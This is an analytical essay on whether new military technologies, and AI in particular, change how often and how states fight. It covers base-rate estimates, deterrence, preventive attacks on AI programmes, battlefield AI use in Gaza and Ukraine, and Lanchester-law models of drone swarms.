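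Nuclear weapons were an enormous technical advance by at least one measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT would produce the same blast as one kilogram of each. This figure grew by a factor of only about 3.5 in the eleven centuries from gunpowder to the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT, while the best of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful. At the earlier pace, an advance that large would have taken about 7,000 years on an exponential trend, or more than 3,000 on a linear one.

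Explosive power per dollar shows no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that building another bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, compared with about $10,400 per ton for TNT itself. Including the cost of developing the bomb raises the estimate to $111,000. These estimates are rough. The price of a bomb comes from a remark by an officer just before the Nagasaki mission, and the TNT figure leaves out the casing and fuse.

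Air forces could already destroy cities before the atomic bomb. A single firebombing raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about as many people as either atomic bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, estimates that the first atomic bombs cost roughly as much per death as firebombing, even including development, and about a tenth as much by 1950. On this view, explosive energy per kilogram jumped in 1945, but the ability to ruin an entire country grew over the following years as stockpiles did. That fits the uncertainty over whether war changed in 1945, around 1950 or in the 1960s.

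Precision strike was a large technical advance that had no clear effect on how often states fought. After the Gulf War, American air-power advocates often said that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter had taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and now took one. The claim was promotional, but even if it exaggerated tenfold, the improvement was huge. The political changes around 1800 came with no comparable technical advance, yet the rate of great-power war fell by about 70%. The size of a technical advance therefore seems to be a poor guide to its effect on the chance of war. Nuclear weapons were different because a government could lose its country even if it was winning the war, a danger that energy per kilogram measures only indirectly.

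### A base rate for the next technology

The table can supply a first estimate for a new technology through the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose we know nothing about the true success rate *p* and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the average of the values of *p*, weighted by how well each fits the record, is:

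∫ *p* × *p*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*s*</sup> d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*s*</sup> d*p* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which prevents a short run of failures from implying that success is impossible.

One of the seven technologies passed the frequency test, so the estimate is 2/9, or 22%. Six passed the conduct test, which gives 7/9, or 78%. Reasonable changes to the list move the frequency estimate a lot but the conduct estimate little.

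| Version of the list | Changed how often states fought | Changed how they fought |
|---|---|---|
| Original seven | 1 of 7: 22% | 6 of 7: 78% |
| Treat the effect of nuclear weapons on frequency as unproven | 0 of 7: 11% | 6 of 7: 78% |
| Leave nuclear weapons out | 0 of 6: 13% | 5 of 6: 75% |
| Add submarines, poison gas and aircraft carriers | 1 of 10: 17% | 8 of 10: 75% |
| Add Napoleon's mass army | 2 of 8: 30% | 7 of 8: 80% |
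| Count colonial conquest as war between states | 2 of 7: 33% | 6 of 7: 78% |
| Merge technologies that spread in the same period | 1 of 4: 33% | 4 of 4: 83% |

The colonial version counts machine guns as a success because they made it much easier for European armies to conquer African and Asian peoples who had none. The merged version treats railways and rifles as one case, tanks and bombing as another, and precision strike and cyber operations as a third. There is a good argument for merging them, because technologies that spread in the same decades were used in the same wars and so can't provide independent tests.

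With so few cases, the estimate also depends heavily on the formula. If we leave nuclear weapons out, there are no successes, and the 13% comes entirely from the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds. Another common method adds half a success and half a failure instead, which lowers the estimate to 7%. Even if every entry in the original table is correct, the 90% range for the underlying rate is 5% to 47% under Laplace's assumption.

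The 78% estimate for conduct is less reliable than it looks, because people are more likely to remember weapons that changed how armies fought. A fairer list would include zeppelins and the pneumatic dynamite gun, which the American navy tried in 1898 and soon gave up, and would produce a lower estimate. The estimate would also fall if a technology had to change the results of battles between equally skilled armies. Biddle's evidence would then count against tanks and precision strike, leaving four successes in seven and an estimate of 56%.

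A reasonable starting estimate is that a technology armed forces already treat as important has between a one in ten and a one in three chance of changing how often states go to war, and a better than even chance of changing how they fight. The first estimate covers both increases and decreases in war. Nuclear weapons probably made war between rivals rarer, while machine guns made colonial conquest easier.

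## Could AI make war between states more or less likely?

A starting estimate based on earlier technologies does not account for what is particular to AI, including whether it would make war more or less common. Nuclear weapons probably made war rarer between some rivals because all-out war would ruin both sides, both could see this, and neither could stop the other from retaliating. AI may not create any of these conditions.

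Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human performance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and how much it will matter. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller (not the John Mueller who considers nuclear weapons irrelevant) does not expect AGI before the 2030s.

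### AI compared with the bomb

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of fighting | Raise it enormously for both sides | Could lower it by replacing soldiers, or raise it by making weapons more accurate |
| Visibility | Tests are easy to detect, and satellites can count silos | Outsiders can see data centres but not what the software can do |
| Spread | Nine owners after eight decades | Companies sell it widely, and civilians and armies use similar systems |
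| Length of a lead | Four years for the American monopoly | Unknown: perhaps months, perhaps permanent |
| Second-strike forces | Made devastating retaliation possible | May help to find and disable them, but also to hide them |

Whether states can agree to limit a weapon depends partly on whether they can see it. A satellite can count missile silos, but a data centre that trains medical software looks like one that trains weapons software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could check compliance only by looking closely enough to learn military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to gain access to government money and markets. It is less clear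 why an army would agree to make its best software easier for rivals to identify.

Brundage is a little more hopeful. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and few factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could in principle add up how a country's known chips had been used and look for unaccounted computing power. That might expose a large secret project, but it would not show how capable the resulting system was.

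Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had expected. A rival can steal software much faster than it can build a uranium plant. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies make the discoveries and then put them to better use itself. But if AGI could improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

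### RAND's six hypotheses

RAND's summary of a 2025 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak lists six ways AI might cause a war. AI could give a state enough of an advantage to attempt aggression, or lead rivals to attack before that state gained the advantage. It could make war cheaper, or cause so much economic and social upheaval that leaders start a conflict abroad to deflect the public's anger. AI could also take military action by accident, or give leaders wrong or hawkish advice.

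Burdette and his co-authors think none of these is likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight limits accidents. These are mostly reasons why major wars are rare in any period. They justify a low initial estimate of the risk, but we can't use them to judge how much AI would change that risk, and AI might weaken some of them.

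The hypothesis about upheaval at home is probably the weakest. The usual example of leaders seeking a distraction is Argentina's unpopular military government, which invaded the Falklands during an economic crisis. But many governments have faced mass unemployment without attacking anyone.

### A sudden shift in power

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't credibly promise to be generous later. If AGI brought explosive economic growth or decisive new weapons, it could create this commitment problem on a very large scale. The resulting war might also be unusually deadly, because a state that fights to prevent its own decline gains little from a partial victory and may continue until it has crippled its opponent. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argued in *Logics of War* (2013) that wars over misjudged strength, by contrast,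 tend to be short, since fighting soon shows who is stronger.

Fearon, whose bargaining model includes this problem, doubts that AGI would cause it between nuclear powers. In his paper for the Perry World House collection, he notes that North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An American AGI might make the United States far richer without enabling it to conquer China, if China could still destroy American cities. Fearon writes that great-power conflict before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He says it is now more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war.

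He also expects AGI to change military power more slowly than enthusiasts predict. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of disagreements about how to do it.

This is a good argument about conquering nuclear states, but states also fight over other things. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an army take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument also gives little reassurance to the 184 United Nations members without nuclear weapons, unless an ally protects them. AI could make war with or between these states more tempting even if the United States and China never fought.

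Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a quick and open race might shorten the risky period. Brundage thinks that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, and that a state might feel it had to strike before a rival neutralised its deterrent. In the bargaining model, uncertainty about strength and rapid changes in strength can both cause war, so each has identified a real danger. But a fast race would make changes in strength more sudden whether or not the competitors shared information, and it would reduce uncertainty only if they did, which they have good reasons not to do.

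People who want the United States to build superintelligence first tend to assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project by force. If superintelligence would not give that advantage, there is much less need to race for it.

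### Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) names four variables that affect whether a state would attack a rival: the shift in the balance of power the state expects, how well a preventive attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whichever state develops it first.

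Burdette and Demelash apply these variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a preventive war is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. The new wording is sensible because a state can sabotage a laboratory without starting a war.

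For example, suppose a state has $1,000 at stake and expects to lose $200 of it if its rival gets AGI first. An attack with a 30% chance of preventing this is worth $60. If a nuclear war would cost the state $10,000, counting lives as well as money, the attack isn't worthwhile if it has more than a 0.6% chance of causing one. If leaders believe instead that they would lose the whole $1,000, they could rationally accept a risk of up to 3%, even though the technology is the same.

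It makes sense that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a state that is behind. The state with AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack. The state that is behind has to guess how close its rival is, and might be attacking a stronger opponent. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, although some Americans wanted it to.

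Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful might make them more willing to attack a rival's programme, but leaving them uninformed also seems reckless. Mueller recommends that the United States avoid overselling AGI's military potential. He admits that the government has little control over such claims, since AI companies need to impress investors.

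### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In a 2010 study, Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked such programmes or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do either when it had fought the target before, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the target was highly autocratic. The table lists the main attacks, including those since 2000.

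| Target | Attacker | Already fighting? | Did the attacker have the bomb? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German heavy-water supplies in Norway, 1943–44 | The Allies | Yes | No | Germany never built a bomb |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Iran | Yes | No | Light damage |
| Osirak again, 1981 | Israel | No | Yes | No military reply; Iraq expanded a secret programme |
| Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactors, 1984–88 | Iraq | Yes | No | Heavy damage |
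| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States and allies | Yes | Yes | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israel | No | Yes | No military reply |
| Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Not since 2024 | Yes | Twelve days of fighting, and more strikes in 2026 |

About twenty states seriously tried to build nuclear weapons, though lists differ. Other states attacked the programmes of four of them, and none of those four is known to have built a bomb. Ten states did build one, counting South Africa, and no foreign government had bombed their programmes beforehand.

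Past attacks on nuclear programs are weak evidence that such attacks work in general, because attackers tended to choose targets that could not hit back very hard. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994. They held back, partly for fear of a wider war, and both countries went on to test bombs. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China, but it never did. That is the best parallel to an attack on American or Chinese AI, because China already had nuclear weapons.

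The record supports Burdette and Demelash on one point. In all three attacks that began in peacetime, the attacker had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop the target from getting them. Israel began all three, though, so the pattern may reflect Israel's behavior more than that of monopolists in general. The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified fit the United States and China today, but they also fit the two countries in 1963, when no attack followed.

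AI programmes would be harder to destroy than most nuclear programmes. Israel removed Iraq's main route to a bomb by destroying one reactor. American AI companies have many data centres and can keep copies of a trained system in several places. If these were destroyed, researchers would still know how to build another system. Mueller thinks that only large physical strikes could cripple the American industry, and that American conventional and nuclear forces already do much to deter them.

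Smaller attacks would be harder to deter. Saboteurs could corrupt software, damage a power supply or assassinate researchers, and the victim might not know whom to blame. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Sabotage that delayed an AI program by six months would achieve a great deal if a six-month lead were decisive, but very little if rivals could soon catch up with the leader.

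India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, which has reduced the risk of such attacks. They exchange lists of the protected sites every January. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres, but this would not protect software or people.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should use the vulnerability of AI projects to prevent a dangerous race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Every state would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already close to this situation.

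MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack in response to research, so a government would have to detect a rival's progress, decide that it had gone too far, and act in time. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American security is unlikely to stop China from tracking progress inside American projects. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might watch a project closely without feeling threatened by it.

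*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why sabotage may be hard to avoid. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

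To see why, suppose, with invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated encounters and pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. The result for repeated encounters is surprising, because repetition is a standard way to enable cooperation in this kind of game.

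Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as losing control of AI. In the invented example, suppose these dangers lower each side's score by 2 unless both hold back. A state that sabotages a restrained rival now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. It still prefers sabotage if it expects sabotage from the other side, so cooperation is not guaranteed, and each government still needs some reason to trust the other.

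*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads it, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack helped stabilise the rivalry by reducing the pressure to strike first.

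Rideout and MAIM are difficult to combine because the threat of sabotage can prevent a race only if AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Mueller already noted in his 2025 paper that a state cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Rideout looks safer because it doesn't require governments to judge one another's progress correctly. But it would not reassure a government that expected to lose everything, and a well-protected rival project might frighten that government even more.

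### False confidence and cheaper fighting

AI could also lead to war by making victory look easier than it is, a danger that Brookings sees in new technology generally. Generals can't inspect a rival's software the way they can count its tanks. If a government shows what its own software can do, the rival may learn how to defeat it.

If war cost less, such mistakes would be more dangerous, because even very slight overconfidence on both sides would be enough to prevent a settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, war costs each side $20, and a peaceful split remains possible as long as neither thinks it has more than a 70% chance of winning. If robots cut the cost to $5 and each side put its chances at 56%, each would want at least $51 to stay at peace, and no split could satisfy both.

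It is unclear whether robots would make war more acceptable to the public. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation published by RAND, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a proposed military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. The study tested only one scenario in one country, and leaders who don't need public support might still find robots tempting. Robots save soldiers' lives only on the side that has them, and they don't protect that side's cities from missiles.

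Fearon suggests that AI might even make leaders less confident. An army that suspects hackers have got into its systems can't be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides worry about this, starting a war becomes riskier for each. He also warns that one side might learn to find every flaw in its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems.

He also guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. This would make conquest harder, but his own history of the great powers suggests it would not necessarily make war rarer.

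### Faster crises

Some analysts fear that automated weapons could escalate a clash before leaders have decided whether they want a war. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this worry and related ones, such as that defence planners might rely on recommendations they can't explain. But it argues that researchers have explored such claims only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. The claims may still be correct, but there is little evidence for them.

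Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. An accidental shot may kill people, but somebody usually has to decide to send the army. This is reassuring only while people make that decision and have enough time to make it properly. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false alarm of 1983, but an automatic system could have done so only if a programmer had foreseen his reasons for doubting it.

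Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. However, an agreement about the final decision does not cover the warnings and advice that leaders receive beforehand, so a president could still decide to use nuclear weapons because of a computer's mistake.

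AI could also give leaders more time. If it analysed a missile warning in one minute instead of ten, leaders would have nine more minutes to check the warning or telephone the other side. Whether they got that time would depend on military procedures, since commanders might use the faster analysis to plan a faster response.

### Could AI make nuclear retaliation impossible?

If AI enabled a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or to block any retaliation, it would remove the main reason to think that nuclear weapons prevent war. Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to give a state this ability. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb and destroy them at nearly the same time, with no chance to rehearse.

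If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all ten would be about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. If the target also had 100 mobile missiles, a 99% chance of destroying each one would give the attacker only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Few leaders would accept these odds, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

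The attempts would not be independent if AI found a single flaw that let an attacker disable every weapon at once, such as a way into the command system. Fearon proposes keeping that system disconnected from other networks and using paper codes as well as encryption. He concedes that nothing would help if AGI could brainwash the people who run it. But he thinks it is pointless to plan against an AGI that can do anything the laws of physics permit, because then every safeguard fails by assumption.

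The defender would also have time to adapt. It could build decoys, put bombs in orbit or smuggle them into the attacker's country. Fearon repeats a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon expects states to respond to AI in similar ways. He thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder than a perfect first strike.

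His case against a perfect first strike is convincing, but deterrence could weaken well before anyone achieved one. A state might not realise how vulnerable its forces had become, since a rival would keep its progress secret, as the United States did when it learned to track Soviet submarines. If the state did suspect this, it might put its weapons on higher alert or give local commanders more freedom to fire. Fearon agrees that new countermeasures bring their own dangers, and that during a crisis each side's fear of a first strike could heighten the other's.

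Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, links these risks both to AI's progress and to what governments believe about that progress. A state that trusts its second-strike forces has little reason to risk using untested AI in its nuclear systems, but one that fears losing those forces may automate warnings or even launches to make sure it can retaliate. Countries with small arsenals would therefore be more likely than the United States or Russia to take such risks, even if AI never made a successful first strike possible.

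Fearon is more worried that AGI might help individuals and small groups do harm, for example by making biological weapons or spreading propaganda that destroys public trust. Their actions could still lead to war between states, because some groups have unclear ties to governments. If one of them killed thousands of people with a pathogen, the victims' government might blame the suspected sponsor and attack it.

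### Better information

AI might prevent some wars by helping governments judge one another's strength, as satellites once did. In 1960 many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few. AI could do something similar by combining images, shipping records and intercepted messages that analysts would never have time to read. Kreps hopes AGI would improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings in this way.

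*AI prediction services and risks of war*, an online essay, suggests another benefit. If AI forecasting made international institutions cheaper to run, peaceful settlement would cost less and war would look less attractive by comparison. The essay acknowledges that this benefit might be small or slow to arrive. Governments would have to trust the same forecasts, and each might suspect its rival of manipulating them.

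Fearon thinks AGI won't be able to predict whether a particular war will happen, because too many small events affect the outcome and there are no comparable cases to test the forecast on. Its estimates of leaders' resolve would be even less reliable than its estimates of military strength, since leaders may not know how much they will risk until they have to decide.

More information can also make a weaker state feel less secure. After 1961 Khrushchev knew that Washington had seen through his boasts about missiles, and some historians think this encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba. Accurate forecasts would also do little to solve a commitment problem. If both governments learned that one of them would have AGI in two years, they would agree about the coming shift in power, but the one without it would still have no guarantee of how its rival would behave afterwards.

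## How is AI changing the way wars are fought and decided?

Armed forces already use AI to steer drones, sort intelligence and choose targets, so recent wars offer some evidence of how it changes fighting. But its effects are hard to separate from those of the cheap drones, missiles and satellites that armies use with it.

### What armies already do with AI

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The military used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that attack together. The article also lists Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela as places where forces have used AI in operations.

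This shows that AI has become part of military planning, but the number of targets does not show how much difference it made. Air forces could already attack on a large scale in 1991, when the American-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in about six weeks. To credit AI with a faster tempo, we would need to know how many targets the same planners could have handled without it.

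Israeli officers told reporters in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. Israel's military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that analysts check targets independently. If the officers were right, AI sped up the once slow work of finding people to attack. But the officers also said that commanders had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so the death toll would depend on limits set by people as well as on the software.

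In Ukraine, AI helps most clearly in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Pilots steer most small attack drones over a video link that the enemy can jam. Some drones now carry software that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and keeps steering if the link fails. This should let more drones hit their targets, and so cause more casualties. But both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

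Cheap drones had made it very dangerous to move near the front before this software was common, so they probably account for most of the change in casualties. They have also helped keep the front almost still. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. But mines, trenches and artillery had already stopped large advances by 2023, so drones are only part of the reason.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, likewise says that large numbers of drones and missiles have allowed America's adversaries to carry out air strikes cheaply. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) treats AI as one of several technologies that help cheap weapons destroy expensive ones, and says these weapons often use commercial parts and fairly simple AI models. The AI in a drone is therefore very different from a large language model that summarises intelligence at headquarters, and progress in one need not improve the other.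 Cheap drones pass the conduct test, as railways and tanks did, because both armies in Ukraine have reorganised to use them, but AI on its own has not clearly passed it.

### Can cheap aircraft beat better ones?

In a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) ask how war would change if AI meant that a shortage of human brainpower no longer limited armed forces. Their assessment, which they call preliminary, covers four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

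ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a prediction that AI will favour quantity. In its example, 950 cheap drones defeat 300 robotic fighters that are each nine times as effective. The calculation uses the square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle, so a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well.

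Let *C* be the number of cheap drones, *Q* the number of better aircraft, and *k* the rate at which one drone destroys enemies. Then:

d*C*/d*t* = −9*kQ* and d*Q*/d*t* = −*kC*

Multiplying the first equation by *C* and the second by 9*Q* makes their right-hand sides equal, so *C*² − 9*Q*² stays constant throughout the battle. Its starting value is 950² − 9 × 300² = 902,500 − 810,000 = 92,500, so about 304 drones remain when the last of the better aircraft is gone. Each side's numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

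The swarm loses about 646 drones to destroy 300 enemy aircraft. The ratio is roughly two for one rather than nine for one because the drones outnumber the enemy from the start. ScienceBlog says the swarm wins every time, but the margin is narrow. A force of 900 drones would only draw, and the swarm of 950 would lose if each enemy aircraft were slightly more than ten times as effective as a drone.

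The factor of nine comes from the Second World War. The RAND researchers estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang, so three times as many Mustangs could have matched the jets. They suggest this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a capable opponent. But nine is not a firm limit, since an earlier RAND analysis, discussed in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, used an advantage of 27 to 1 over Chinese aircraft.

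Quantity has always been useful, but a side that relied on it usually had to spend more. AI could change that because a robotic aircraft needs no trained pilot or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the price of 300 better aircraft would buy 1,410 drones, and each better aircraft would need to be more than 22 times as effective as a drone for its side to win.

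Drones may not stay that cheap. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes autonomous aircraft as a potentially more affordable alternative to crewed fighters, but notes that weapon prices tend to rise faster than inflation. The RAND researchers also warn the Pentagon against loading its robots with expensive features. If an aircraft were nine times as effective as a drone, and the drone cost more than a third as much, the same budget would no longer buy enough drones to win.

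### When the square law fails

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result of the example.

| Assumption | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Drones | About 304 |
| The drones arrive in two groups of 475 | Better aircraft | About 200 |
| The drones' kill rate is 20% lower | Better aircraft | About 99 |
| The better aircraft are 27 times as effective | Better aircraft | About 238 |
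| Neither side can aim at individual aircraft | Better aircraft | About 194 |

Two groups of 475 lose because the better aircraft can defeat one group before facing the other. A shortage of airfields or radio channels could easily force the drones to split up like this. In the last row, both sides fire into an area and hope to hit something. A larger force gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels one of the two advantages of numbers. Lanchester's linear law therefore applies instead, and the comparison becomes 950 against 9 × 300 = 2,700.

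Atkinson, Kress and MacKay find that when targeting is imperfect, the square law usually still holds, but with a penalty on how effectively each unit can kill. Limits on how many units can deploy, and on how many losses a side will accept, increase the penalty. In the RAND example, a penalty of just over 10% on the drones would make them lose. Robots may ease the limit on losses, since a commander who would never sacrifice two-thirds of his pilots might accept losing two-thirds of his drones.

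The square law may also describe a small fight but not a whole campaign. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, assumed that the law held within each sector of a front and asked whether a similar law held for the whole front. He found that the answer depended on how quickly commanders could get information, make decisions and move forces, relative to the length of a breakthrough battle. A side with more troops overall can lose if those troops are in the wrong place.

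### Hiding, commanding and hacking

The RAND researchers think that AI could help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching, although better sensors and faster analysis seem to favour the searcher. They imagine "fog of war machines", programs that would direct swarms of decoys, produce fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. Famous deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could plan new ones continuously.

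They also point out that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. More computing power may not help enough as the number of possible explanations grows. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that is very hard in the worst case can be manageable in most cases, and an army needs only a good enough answer. The hider also has to solve a difficult planning problem. The better argument is that no computer can analyse information it doesn't have, and decoys are often cheap. This supports Fearon's doubts about whether an attacker could find every missile in a nuclear arsenal.

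If hiding becomes easier, however, numbers may matter less. The square law depends on aimed fire, and drones that can't tell aircraft from decoys will waste many of their shots. Greater numbers therefore help a side most when it can hide its own forces and still find the enemy's.

The RAND researchers expect mission command to survive, and they reject the popular predictions that one AI general will direct everything or that swarms will decide for themselves. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes mission command as NATO's official philosophy, in which senior leaders set the aim and the acceptable risk and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve the aim. The RAND researchers say its main justification is that headquarters and a unit at the front each know things the other doesn't. AI can make both better at using what they know, but it doesn't remove this difference.

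The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* makes a similar case with a scene from Ukraine. An officer sees only the few facts relevant to her position and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the rest. But the same technology could let headquarters watch every soldier, and a nervous general might prefer to give the orders himself. Mission command is most likely to survive where the enemy can cut communications, because local commanders then have to make decisions without headquarters.

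Cyber defence is the most hopeful part of the assessment. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, so the defender has to deal with all of them. AI could help the defender by writing software with fewer flaws. For example, if an attacker had a 5% chance of finding each flaw, they would almost certainly find at least one in software with 100 flaws, but the chance would fall to about 40% in software with ten.

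Even so, a defender who removes nine flaws in ten still leaves the attacker a good chance of success. Armed forces also run much old software that they can't quickly replace, and attackers can use AI to search it for flaws. The RAND researchers add that AI systems themselves become targets. An enemy who took over an AI program that monitors a network for intruders could reach everything the program protects.

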